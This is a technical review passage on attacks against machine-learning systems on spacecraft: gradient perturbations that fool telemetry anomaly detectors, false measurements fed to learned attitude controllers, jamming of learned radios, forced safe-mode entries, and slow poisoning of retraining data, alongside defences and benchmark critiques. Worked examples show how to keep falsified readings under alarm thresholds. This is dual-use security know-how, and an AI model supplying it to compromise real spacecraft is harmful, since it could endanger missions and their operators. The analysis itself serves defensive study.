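*scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a draft proposal for a new command protocol, states that many older, commercial and small satellites send frames without encryption or authentication. It gives no count, and its author has a reason to stress the problem.

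None of this protects a detector on the spacecraft from the replayed battery readings. The malicious program swaps the temperature on the software bus, where the detector reads it. The radio software later puts the same false temperature into a frame, gives the frame a new number and calculates a valid tag. The ground station correctly verifies that the frame came from the spacecraft recently and unchanged, but the archive stores a temperature from an earlier orbit under today's date.

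Message tags on the bus would have blocked the rogue star tracker program, but they would not be enough to stop replay, because the program could record a tagged orientation and publish it again later. The star tracker would also have to number its messages, and every program that uses them would have to keep track of the last number it accepted. An attacker who controls the star tracker can still put old orientations into new messages and sign them with the star tracker's key.

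## Small changes made to values in transit

A man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts a reading, alters it and passes it on. Because each altered value starts from the live one, it has fresh noise and still changes with the spacecraft's orbit and commands, so it lacks most of the clues that reveal a replay. Random errors of a tenth of a degree largely cancel out inside a model, but an attacker can make errors of the same size add up by shifting each value in the direction that moves the model's score most.

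An attacker could alter an onboard detector's telemetry through a compromised program that handles it on the way to the model, or a ground detector's telemetry from inside the ground station's network. An authentication tag would expose a change only if the attacker made it after the sender calculated the tag.

### Finding the direction

Suppose a detector forecasts the next battery temperature from a window of the last 60 readings. Its loss $L$ measures how wrong the forecast is, for example as the squared difference between forecast and measurement. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how steeply the loss rises or falls as each reading changes. The list of these slopes is the gradient, $\nabla_s L$, where $s$ is the window. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised in 2014 for images, turns the gradient into a set of changes:

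$$\eta=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows. The model receives $s+\eta$, its loss goes up, and the detector may raise a false alarm. To hide a fault, the attacker subtracts $\eta$ instead.

A simple forecaster shows why this works. It multiplies each of the 60 readings by a weight and adds the results. Thirty-five of the weights are +0.1 and 25 are −0.1, so they sum to 1 and a steady temperature produces a correct forecast. Raising every reading by 0.1 °C raises the forecast by 0.1 °C. Random changes of ±0.1 °C typically move it by about 0.08 °C. If the attacker instead raises each reading that has a positive weight by 0.1 °C and lowers the rest by the same amount, the forecast rises by 0.6 °C, which is the alarm threshold in the earlier battery examples.

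The same trick can hide a fault. If the battery suddenly becomes 1 °C too warm, the attacker can raise the forecast by 0.6 °C and lower the new reading by 0.1 °C, which leaves a residual of only 0.3 °C.

In a neural network, the gradient changes as the readings change, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the allowed range and takes repeated steps, recalculating the gradient before each one. After each step, it pulls back any reading that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.

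### Attacks on SMAP, MSL and KOMPSAT-5 telemetry

In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) applied both methods to telemetry anomaly detectors. They used recordings from NASA's soil-moisture satellite SMAP, its Mars Science Laboratory rover (MSL) and South Korea's KOMPSAT-5 satellite, as well as server data and a synthetic dataset. They ran all the tests on the ground.

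They standardised each channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. For a battery whose temperature has a standard deviation of 3 °C, that would allow changes of up to 0.3 °C. The PGD attack took 40 steps.

The detectors differed considerably. MTAD-GAT uses a graph neural network to learn how channels relate, and combines forecasting with reconstruction. MSCRED is a reconstruction detector. CLMPPCA forecasts telemetry with a convolutional LSTM and a statistical model, and the Korea Aerospace Research Institute (KARI) was using it for KOMPSAT-5.

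The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector. In the black-box attack, Tariq and colleagues calculated the changes on a simpler substitute model and applied them to the real detector.

| Detector and data | No attack | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box | PGD, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
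| MTAD-GAT, MSL | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, SMAP | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |
| MSCRED, synthetic | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |

Tariq and colleagues report prediction errors for ten KOMPSAT-5 subsystems. PGD increased the error in all ten, by a factor of between about 5 and about 42. In the subsystem with the largest increase, the error rose from 0.081 to 3.391. Tariq and colleagues describe the increase as "up to twentyfold" in the text, which understates the results in their table.

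The drop to 0% performance reported in the abstract comes from a separate experiment on general time-series classification, in which two kinds of network fell from 100% accuracy to 0% on a small dataset called Coffee. The lowest F1 score on spacecraft data is 0.50, for KOMPSAT-5.

CLMPPCA's F1 score of 0.50 under attack is hard to interpret. According to the paper, its error was always above the threshold during the attacks, so the detector flagged everything. But only 1% of the KOMPSAT-5 data are anomalous, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.02. A detector that flagged nothing would score 0.50 if its F1 were averaged over the normal and anomalous classes. MSCRED's results have a similar problem, because its recall under attack is 0.500 and flagging everything would make it 1. The increase in the raw errors is better evidence that the attack worked.

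The paper also reports that the researchers who developed CLMPPCA reproduced the attack on KARI's deployed system, which was offline while developers looked for defences. Tariq and Woo were among those researchers, so this wasn't an independent check.

### False alarms and hidden faults

Tariq and colleagues describe two goals: making normal telemetry look anomalous and making anomalies look normal. Their evidence is much stronger for the first. Their attack increases the loss, and a larger loss means a higher anomaly score in a forecasting detector. An attacker trying to hide a fault would need to reduce the loss.

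The paper's account of the hidden faults is also inconsistent. The main text attributes MTAD-GAT's lower score on MSL to many false alarms, but an appendix says the detector flagged fewer anomalies on MSL under attack and so missed more of them.

The water-system experiments by Erba and colleagues give better evidence that an attacker can hide faults. Besides replaying old readings, they searched for altered readings that would minimise the reconstruction error, which is what hiding a fault requires. On recordings from the WADI testbed, changing 4 of the 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. They limited how many sensors the attacker could alter, but not how far each value could move, so some of the changes may have been large.

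### How much the attacker has to know

The white-box attack requires the model's structure and weights. A malicious program on the spacecraft might be able to read them from memory, and an intruder on the ground might copy them before upload. Tariq and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to know the model this completely in their setting, because firewalls protect most of the systems and hide the model parameters.

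The black-box results suggest that keeping the model secret helps only somewhat. The attack using a substitute model caused about 85% of the white-box attack's drop in F1 on MSL and about two-thirds of it on SMAP. On KOMPSAT-5, it produced errors roughly half as large as those from the white-box attack.

However, an attacker needs suitable data to train the substitute. Tariq and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get such data from public sources or by probing simulations. The SMAP and MSL recordings are public, but access to the KOMPSAT-5 data required security clearance. An outsider would have had much more trouble building the substitute than the researchers did.

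A program that can listen to the software bus could collect its own data, much as Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker did by eavesdropping on the plant's normal operation. The attacker then trained an autoencoder, the kind of network used in reconstruction detectors, to turn anomalous readings into normal-looking ones. The attacker never queried the detector, because a failed attempt could have raised the alarm. The altered readings fooled detectors based on autoencoders, LSTMs and CNNs.

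### Rounding, on/off values and readings already sent

Tariq and colleagues limited the altered values only by $\varepsilon$, but real telemetry also restricts which values a packet can carry. Suppose a battery channel uses 8 bits to cover −40 to 60 °C, which makes each step about 0.4 °C. An attacker who may change a reading by at most 0.3 °C must then leave it alone or exceed that limit. With steps of 0.1 °C, rounding would weaken the attack only slightly. A program that alters the temperature after flight software has converted it to an ordinary decimal number avoids this restriction.

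On/off values, such as whether a heater is on, are a bigger obstacle because they have no valid values in between, and software could reject anything other than 0 or 1. The public SMAP and MSL data include command indicators of this kind. An attack that adds a small change to every input would turn them into fractions that no real spacecraft would produce. An attacker could avoid this by changing only continuous measurements, but the effect on the score would probably be weaker.

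Timing also limits the attacker. Each battery reading is passed on only once, but it stays in the forecaster's window for 60 minutes and has a different weight each minute. FGSM calculates changes for each window separately, so it may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. In the simple forecaster, the 0.6 °C shift depends on every change matching its weight. The shift may largely disappear a minute later, when the readings have all moved along by one place, and a single residual of 0.6 °C wouldn't trigger an alarm that averages five residuals.

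The loss also depends on the next measurement, which a recording already contains. A live attacker would have to estimate it, because it hasn't arrived when they alter the window. This isn't hard for a slowly changing temperature.

Erba and colleagues addressed the timing problem with an attack that calculated each set of changes within milliseconds, using only readings that had already arrived, and they demonstrated it on a physical testbed. This makes real-time attacks plausible in general, but a malicious program on a spacecraft would have to run its calculations on the flight computer without delaying other software. One FGSM step takes about as much computation as a few runs of the detector, and 40 PGD steps take 40 times as much as one FGSM step.

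### Editing some of the channels

The $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 applies separately to every reading in every channel. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one, which is partly why the attack is so effective. When Tariq and colleagues instead limited the total change to MSCRED's input, most of their attacks had almost no effect. The one that worked was designed to concentrate the change in a few values.

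An attacker who has compromised one sensor can't alter every channel, though a program that controls the whole software bus might be able to. Tariq and colleagues mention a compromised sensor as a possible way in, but their experiments don't show what an attacker could achieve with one.

In the water-system test, altering readings from four of the 82 sensors was enough, but the attacker could choose the four most useful. On a spacecraft, the channels available to the attacker would depend on which unit had been compromised. If that unit reported only battery temperatures, the unaltered channels could still reveal the attack, as they can with a replay.

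### Benchmarks and scores that flatter detectors

The starting scores in these experiments are also doubtful. SMAP and MSL have been standard test data for years, but *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) reports that anomalies make up about 13% of SMAP and 11% of MSL, which it calls unrealistic because anomalies are supposed to be rare. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) adds that many anomalies in NASA's data come near the end of the recordings, so an algorithm could do well just by flagging the last readings. It also finds so many labelling errors in the classic benchmarks that a perfect score should arouse suspicion.

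Point adjustment, a common scoring method, can greatly overstate a detector's performance. A detector that flags one reading in an anomaly gets credit for all of them, as *AnomalyBERT* (2023) explains. Suppose 10% of the data are anomalous and each anomaly lasts 300 readings. A program that raises an alarm at random on 1% of readings has a 95% chance of hitting each anomaly at least once. Its F1 score is about 0.93 with point adjustment and about 0.02 without it.

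According to *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that uniformly random predictions could outscore state-of-the-art detectors under point adjustment, and that the random predictions' score approaches 1 as anomalies get longer. Tariq and colleagues don't say whether they used point adjustment. If they did, MTAD-GAT's high scores before the attack are weak evidence that it could find faults.

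The method makes some sense because one alarm may be enough for an operator to start investigating a fault. But it can understate or overstate an attack's effect. Suppressing 299 of 300 alarms leaves the score unchanged, while suppressing the last one as well makes it fall sharply.

Sarfraz and colleagues found that simple methods matched or beat complex deep detectors on the usual benchmarks. When they replaced trained deep models with linear approximations, performance stayed about the same. The simple weighted forecaster above may therefore be a more realistic stand-in for a deep detector than it looks.

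Newer studies have begun to drop these practices. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD, a benchmark with corrected labels, and abandons point adjustment. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, tested a detector on two missions from ESA's annotated telemetry, strictly in date order. They report F0.5 scores of 0.700 and 0.698; F0.5 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. These scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones, but they are a more believable measure of how well detectors work when not under attack.

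### A newer attack on MSL data

Published gradient attacks on detectors trained on ESA's benchmark are hard to find. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes an ESA-funded competition on hidden triggers in telemetry forecasters, but those triggers are planted during training.

The most relevant recent attack is in *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026), which measures the size of a change by dynamic time warping (DTW). DTW lines up two series before comparing them, so a temperature curve that arrives slightly early or late counts as almost unchanged. This gives the attacker more options than altering each value separately. The attacker knew everything about the detector and had unlimited computing power. On MSL, the attack reduced the F1 score of a detector called COUTA from 0.896 to 0.694.

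Tariq and colleagues found a similar fall for MTAD-GAT, a different detector, under a different attack. Liu and colleagues used point adjustment, so the same doubts apply to their scores.

### Making detectors more resistant

Adversarial training exposes a model to altered data while it learns. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, trained a detector together with a second network that looks for short stretches of normal data where a disturbance would most increase the anomaly score. It replaces readings there with a value close to each channel's average. The detector learns to keep its score low for both versions:

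$$\mathcal{L}_D=A(X)+\gamma A(\tilde X),$$

where $A$ is the anomaly score, $X$ the original window, $\tilde X$ the disturbed one and $\gamma$ the weight given to resisting disturbance.

The defence made the model more accurate on ordinary data, though defences of this kind often make a model less accurate. Removing the second network lowered the detection score on all ten datasets, from 0.31 to 0.08 in one case and from 0.30 to 0.28 in another. The score was a stricter measure than point-adjusted F1.

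However, none of the ten datasets was SMAP or MSL, and Hojjati and Armanfard tested resistance only to random and drifting noise, not to a gradient attack on the finished detector. The training is also meant to reduce false alarms. A detector that learns to ignore short disturbances might be more likely to miss a short fault, and they didn't test whether an attacker could exploit that. Citing earlier research, Tariq and colleagues warn that training against one type of attack can make a model more vulnerable to others.

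Liu and colleagues took a different approach, randomised smoothing, which works with a detector that has already been trained. It makes 1,000 copies of each window, adds different random noise to each and uses the median anomaly score. The noise makes it possible to prove a limit on what an attacker can do. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's total change has size $r$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the median score for the altered window must lie between these two percentiles of the scores for the original:

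$$\Phi(-r/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r=\sigma=0.5$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 84th percentile is below the alarm threshold, no change of that size can cause a false alarm.

The guarantee is weak against small changes spread over many channels. A change of 0.1 to each of 50 readings in 25 channels has a total size of about 3.5, and at the same noise level the guarantee puts practically no limit on how far such a change can move the median score. Liu and colleagues converted the guarantee into DTW distance. For COUTA on MSL, it covered an average distance of only 0.057, and it covered nothing for 44% of the windows. Their attack used a distance of 1.0. The defended detector still did better under that attack, with an F1 of 0.784 compared with 0.694 without the defence, but this improvement was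 measured against one attack and is not guaranteed for others.

The effect on ordinary accuracy was erratic:

| Detector and data, no attack | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| COUTA, MSL | 0.911 | 0.706 |
| TimesNet, MSL | 0.744 | 0.910 |
| DeepSVDDTS, MSL | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| COUTA, SMAP | 0.794 | 0.961 |
| TimesNet, SMAP | 0.783 | 0.910 |
| DeepSVDDTS, SMAP | 0.694 | 0.719 |

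Liu and colleagues attribute the improvements to steadier decisions, which is possible. But COUTA's score on MSL fell to 0.706 at one noise level and rose back up to 0.830 when they doubled the noise. Such swings make it hard to give a typical drop in score, and point adjustment may cause some of them.

The amount of computing needed is easier to estimate. A battery detector that makes one decision a minute would have to run about 17 times a second. A very small model might run that fast on a spacecraft processor, but a detector that reads dozens of channels every second would need 1,000 runs a second.

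## Learned controllers acting on false measurements

A learned controller acts on false data without waiting for an alarm, typically at least once a second. Its actions change the spacecraft's true state, and the sensors' measurements of that new state can hide the problem.

### A true error of half a degree, reported as zero

Imagine a satellite that should point its camera straight down. Its attitude sensor develops a constant bias of 0.5°, either through a fault or because a malicious program is impersonating the star tracker. If $\theta_t$ is the true pointing error and $b$ the bias, the controller receives

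$$y_t=\theta_t+b.$$

Each second, the controller turns the satellite far enough to remove a fifth of the measured error:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-0.2\,y_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y_{t+1}=0.8\,y_t.$$

| Seconds after the bias appears | Reported error | True error | Distance from the target on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50° | 0° | 0 km |
| 5 | 0.16° | −0.34° | 2.9 km |
| 10 | 0.05° | −0.45° | 3.9 km |
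| 20 | 0.01° | −0.49° | 4.3 km |

The pointing error reported in telemetry settles at zero, while the true error settles at −0.5°. From an altitude of 500 km, that is about 4.4 km on the ground (500 × tan 0.5°), so a camera with a view 5 km wide would miss its target.

The attack appears in the reported error only as a jump at the start, and an attacker can avoid even that by introducing the bias gradually. If the bias grows by 0.001° per second, the reported error never exceeds 0.005°, but the satellite is half a degree off after a little over eight minutes. The gyroscopes register the turn, but on a cheap satellite it would probably be too slow to distinguish from their own errors.

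A conventional controller fails in the same way, because the calculation depends only on the controller driving the measured error to zero, which all attitude controllers are meant to do.

### The same effect in orbit

InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite developed by the University of Würzburg with the Technical University of Berlin, carries both a learned and a conventional attitude controller. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made the satellite repeat the same test turn by overwriting the attitude stored in its software with a value 120° away from the target. The satellite hadn't moved, but whichever controller was running turned it to correct an error that existed only in software. The test was harmless, but an attacker who could write to the same variable could cause the same turn.

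A sensor bias could also affect the reported accuracy of these tests. InnoCube has no star tracker, and its other attitude sensors did not yet give an accurate continuous result, so the software calculated the attitude by adding up gyroscope readings. A gyroscope measures the rate of turn, so a constant offset becomes a steadily growing attitude error. Calibration in orbit found an offset of 0.76° a second on one axis. Uncorrected, this offset would have caused an error of 87° over the 114 seconds of the first test manoeuvre.

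A much smaller offset may have remained. After that manoeuvre, the telemetry showed errors below 1° on every axis for 276 seconds, but a remaining offset of 0.005° a second would have turned the satellite by 1.4° in that time without affecting the telemetry errors. Djebko and colleagues therefore advise readers to interpret the numbers qualitatively.

### Tests in space so far

The first InnoCube test took place on 30 October 2025, during a ground station pass. The controller was a small neural network trained entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning. Once a second, it turned 39 input values into torques for three reaction wheels. In two sessions that December, it came within 1° of the target in all 13 manoeuvres. The conventional controller did so in 5 of 13, but nobody had tuned it after launch, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better.

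Djebko and colleagues limited unsupervised experiments to 15 minutes and used what they call a safety cage to cap the speed and acceleration of the wheels. A separate monitor would disable the controller if the satellite turned faster than 20° a second on any axis, but it never had to.

Of the two safeguards, the caps would withstand false data better because they apply whatever attitude the sensors report. Given the published sizes of the wheels and the satellite, they would let a controller acting on false data spin InnoCube from rest to as much as about 12° a second around two of its axes and 24° around the third. The monitor compares the measured rotation rate with its limit, so it would miss an excessive spin if the gyroscope reported too low a rate.

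In *World Premiere in Space* (2025), the University of Würzburg called the test a world first for satellites. An earlier project on OPS-SAT had planned to let a learned model adjust a conventional controller's commands, but the model had full control only in simulation and ground tests.

Another learned controller had already flown inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, a US Naval Research Laboratory team used it to steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that moves with fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. The undocking fell short of its half-metre target but was within the accepted margin, according to *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space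 Deployment* (2025).

The first attempt to redock failed. Chapin and colleagues couldn't establish the cause but suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position. Onboard software detected that the position error had exceeded its limit and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

In this incident, the safeguard worked under a plausible natural fault. It would have offered less protection against a steady bias like the one in the pointing example. A bias that left the reported error near zero would not have triggered the switch to the standard controller, which also relies on the robot's position estimate.

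In July 2026, AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, announced that a neural network had controlled a satellite in orbit. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the network pointed the satellite at its target within a single orbit. Würzburg had announced its test more than eight months earlier, although Infobae describes AFRL's as the first time AI had directly controlled an essential spacecraft function.

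The AFRL flight carried two safeguards, a watchdog to detect situations the developers had not verified and guardrails to enforce safety limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", in which they recorded what they would have done but could not take control. No published account of these flights mentions a test with falsified measurements.

### What learning adds to the problem

A neural network can behave unpredictably when its inputs fall outside the range of its training data. Djebko and colleagues tried to widen that range by varying the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by 15% and adding sensor noise 20% stronger than they had measured in a vacuum chamber. A forged measurement can still fall outside these limits, for example by combining an orientation, a turning rate and a set of wheel speeds that would never occur together. A simple linear controller's response to such a combination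 is predictable, because its torque doubles when the error doubles, up to the limit of the wheels. Engineers would have to run a neural network to find out how it responds.

A learned controller can tolerate some conditions that were missing from its training. InnoCube's reaction wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start, and their measured speeds could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The training simulation included neither effect, but the team saw no resulting problem with the controller's behaviour. However, these faults occurred by chance, and an attacker would look for the inputs that the controller handles worst.

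Learned controllers also come with weaker guarantees of stability, the property that errors die out instead of growing. Chapin and colleagues point out that engineers can analyse classical control methods mathematically but cannot yet formally verify reinforcement learning to the same level.

InnoCube's conventional controller shows what such an analysis can provide. For small errors about one axis, its published gains and the satellite's dimensions give roughly

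$$\ddot\theta=-0.047\,\theta-0.35\,\dot\theta.$$

This equation and the controller's one-second cycle determine how much delay the controller can tolerate. Pointing errors still die out when the readings are two seconds old, but at three seconds the controller keeps correcting for errors that have already passed, and the satellite swings back and forth with growing amplitude. An attacker who could delay messages by three seconds could therefore cause this swinging without falsifying any of them.

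There is no equally short calculation for the learned controller. Its developers would have to simulate many delays from many starting positions, and the results would cover only the cases they tried. A delay might also mislead the controller about how the satellite is responding. The network receives two consecutive measurements and its own last command, which together show that response. If the measurements are late but the command is not, the wheels appear slow to respond.

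### Experiments with falsified observations

Most experiments on this problem use simulated robots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a second network trained, like the controller, by reinforcement learning to make small changes to the controller's observations. The researchers tested it in four simulated control tasks.

FGSM, the gradient method described earlier, finds the worst change for one moment. A trained adversary can plan ahead, accepting a harmless-looking error now because it makes the next one worse. Planning would probably make an attack on a satellite more effective, because almost nothing in orbit slows a rotation once it has started, and the effects of small torque errors add up.

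Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, consider four known attacks on similar benchmarks and report that such attacks significantly reduce performance. Their defence looks for altered observations and cleans them before the controller uses them. It did about as well as the best adversarial training, without exposing the controller to attacks during training.

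How freely an attacker can falsify measurements depends on where the false data enter the system. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) argues that physical realism greatly limits the attacker, who can't suspend gravity or create an obstacle for a drone out of nothing. That limit applies when the attacker alters the scene in front of a sensor. A program that forges messages on the software bus can write any value, although wildly unrealistic values are easier to catch.

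Work on drones is closer to spacecraft control. *ASGARD* (2026) mentions ARMOR, a method that trains a drone's controller using a "teacher" that has information about the sensor spoofing. *ASGARD* also describes attacks that alter the controller's commands after it issues them, which accurate measurements do not protect against.

No one seems to have published a comparable attack on a learned controller for spacecraft attitude, docking or collision avoidance. The ESA-funded *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) studies attacks on networks that estimate another spacecraft's position and orientation during a rendezvous. These networks provide input to a docking controller but don't steer the spacecraft themselves. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) combines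 learned docking guidance with an estimator that handles late or out-of-sync measurements, but it treats delay as an ordinary engineering problem.

Docking controllers are not yet reliable enough to make the effect of an attack easy to isolate. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a network to dock a refuelling spacecraft in simulation. It succeeded in 78.7% of attempts, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points. A conventional controller succeeded every time but broke operational limits on 33.1% of time steps, about three times the network's rate.

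One of those limits was a maximum closing speed that depended on the distance to the other spacecraft. If a false measurement made the distance look greater than it was, the network could stay within the limit for that false distance and the spacecraft would still arrive too fast. The design has no supervisory monitor to detect this.

*An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* describes a simulator that could serve as a model for the missing experiment. The simulator injected 16,590 faults of six kinds, including bias, drift, frozen values and lost data, into a simulated satellite's control loop, so the satellite's motion responded to them. However, the paper's learned model was a fault detector, and no fault lasted longer than two seconds. In the pointing example, a bias that short would turn the satellite by less than 0.2°, so a test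 of a learned controller would need false readings that last for minutes.

### Radios that learn to avoid jamming

An attacker can control part of the input to a learned anti-jamming radio in operation by transmitting interference, because interference is what the radio measures. Falsifying an attitude measurement, by contrast, requires some way to reach the sensor or the bus. During training, the radio observes which frequencies are jammed, chooses one to transmit on and receives a reward when the message gets through.

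A radio that chooses at random among four channels loses a quarter of its messages to a jammer that can block one channel at a time. If the jammer always sweeps through the channels in order during training, the radio may learn to use the channel the jammer has just left and lose no messages. A real jammer could sweep for a while and then stop on channel 3. The radio would move to channel 3, stay there and lose every message.

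Training against more varied jammers would remove this weakness. Letting the radio keep learning in orbit would help it adapt, but the jammer would then supply some of the training data. Message authentication doesn't help with either problem, because the radio responds to energy on a frequency, not message content.

Shigol and colleagues report that researchers have tested such radios for satellites only in simulation, and they describe the work as experimental. In their abstract, they call anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection especially vulnerable, but in their results they give both lower risk scores than the other three applications they assessed. The scores depend partly on weights they call heuristic, so the scores are poor evidence for either ranking. It is more certain that a jammer on the ground can influence the model in such a radio, and that a successful attack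 would make the spacecraft lose radio contact rather than control of its pointing.

### Forcing a spacecraft into safe mode

An attacker may be able to use false data to switch a controller off rather than deceive it. When InnoCube exceeded a limit, its software would disable the controller, stop commanding the wheels and wait for operators to reset the system. This rule is sensible for an experiment, but a single false gyroscope reading above 20° a second could end a session. An attacker who repeated this after every reset could keep the controller off indefinitely.

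InnoCube could afford to wait. It has solar panels on all its long sides and gains energy even while tumbling. A satellite that has to turn its panels towards the Sun in safe mode is worse off, because it must use power, and sometimes propellant, to get there. It also stops doing its job. If $T_{\text{up}}$ is the average time between entries into safe mode and $T_{\text{down}}$ the time needed to recover, the share of time it spends working is

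$$A=\frac{T_{\text{up}}}{T_{\text{up}}+T_{\text{down}}}.$$

Without smoothing, the battery detector from the earlier examples raised about four false alarms a day. If each one triggered safe mode and recovery took six hours, the satellite would work for six hours on average and then lose six to recovery, so $A$ would be 50% even without an attacker. An attacker who set off the alarm ten minutes after each recovery would reduce $A$ to under 3%.

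This is easier than hiding a fault, because the false data only have to cross a threshold and don't have to look believable for long. Shigol and colleagues mention a similar threat to collision avoidance, in which fake debris forces a satellite into unnecessary manoeuvres, though they class it as speculative.

Operators who face repeated interruptions may raise the limit or turn the protection off, which leaves the satellite exposed when it really starts to spin. Running a safeguard in shadow mode first, as AFRL did, lets operators count how often it would interrupt a healthy spacecraft before they allow it to, but doesn't measure how often an attacker could trigger it.

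## Retraining on corrupted telemetry

False readings normally stop affecting a detector once they leave its input window. If they enter the training data, they change the model itself, and the damage can last until someone trains a new model without them. When an attacker does this on purpose, security researchers call it poisoning.

### Why models need new data

Normal telemetry changes during a mission. An ageing battery has a higher internal resistance, so it warms up more under the same load. A satellite at 500 km spends up to about 36 minutes of each orbit in Earth's shadow, but at some times of year it may spend much less time there, or none. The battery in the earlier examples cools by 0.25 °C a minute in shadow. If its time in shadow is ten minutes shorter, it comes out 2.5 °C warmer than an old model predicts, unless the model accounts for the Sun's position. A new mission phase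 may switch equipment on or off and change the pattern again.

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues write in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) that teams must regularly retrain or fine-tune telemetry models to keep up with such changes. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data instead of starting from scratch.

Whether operators retrain a model from scratch or fine-tune it affects how long corrupted data do harm. Suppose operators train a battery model from scratch every week on the last 90 days of telemetry. One corrupted week then influences every new model for about three months. If they fine-tune instead, the corrupted week can influence later models even after operators have deleted the data, because each new model starts from the previous model's parameters.

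### Gaps, old recordings and false values in the archive

Missing data do the most harm when the gaps follow a pattern. If an attacker floods the data bus each time the satellite enters shadow, the archive will contain few examples of a battery starting to cool. A model trained on that archive may raise false alarms when those readings do get through. If software filled the gaps by repeating the last value, the model may instead learn that constant readings are normal in shadow, and fail to detect a sensor stuck at one value.

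Retraining on replayed data keeps a model out of date. Suppose the battery has aged and now runs 0.8 °C warmer than when the attacker recorded it. A model retrained on the replay still predicts the old temperature, so when the true readings return, a healthy battery sets off the 0.6 °C alarm. A replay that hides an overheating battery also keeps that fault out of the training data.

An undetected fault or attack may also enter the archive as normal data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how this affects 11 detectors. They trained the detectors offline on supposedly normal recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. They contaminated the training data in three ways: adding random attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average normal reading, and adding noise to some normal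 records. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean training set.

The attack records did the most damage, especially to detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data. This makes sense, because a new attack's neighbours can then include similar attacks. A detector's accuracy after training on clean data did not predict how well it would perform after training on corrupted data.

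The noise had little effect, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each channel's own. It was also random, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of false values that all err in the same direction. Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using uncorrupted data, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. An intruder in a real archive might corrupt those data too.

### Moving "normal" half a degree at a time

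Retraining only on data that raised no alarm keeps out large errors, but an attacker can keep each error below the alarm threshold and let the effects build up over successive updates.

Suppose a malicious program on the software bus adds 0.5 °C to every reading from a battery that is normally at 20 °C. The detector raises an alarm only when a reading differs from the model's prediction by more than 0.6 °C, so, ignoring noise, it doesn't flag the false readings. If the next update fits the model fully to those readings, it predicts 20.5 °C. The program then raises its offset to 1 °C, which produces readings of 21 °C, again 0.5 °C above the prediction. After ten such updates, the model predicts 25 °C and the detector has raised no alarm. This takes ten weeks with weekly updates or ten days with daily ones.

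If the program stops just as the battery really overheats to 25 °C, the detector raises no alarm. But if the battery is still at a healthy 20 °C, the true readings are 5 °C below the expected 25 °C and trigger the alarm. The attacker therefore has to time the end of the deception carefully, or leave enough clean readings in the training data for the model to accept the whole range.

The arithmetic above ignores noise, which makes the attack harder. With the usual standard deviation of 0.2 °C, an offset of 0.5 °C pushes the average of five residuals over the threshold about one time in eight. An offset of 0.3 °C does so only about once in 2,500 readings, but it takes 17 updates to move "normal" by 5 °C. A program that replaces the readings completely could keep the 0.5 °C offset by publishing values with less noise.

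Moving the model only part of the way towards the new data at each update slows the attack. If each update moves the expected temperature a fifth of the way, ten updates move it by 1 °C. But the drift has no upper limit, and the model also adapts more slowly to ageing.

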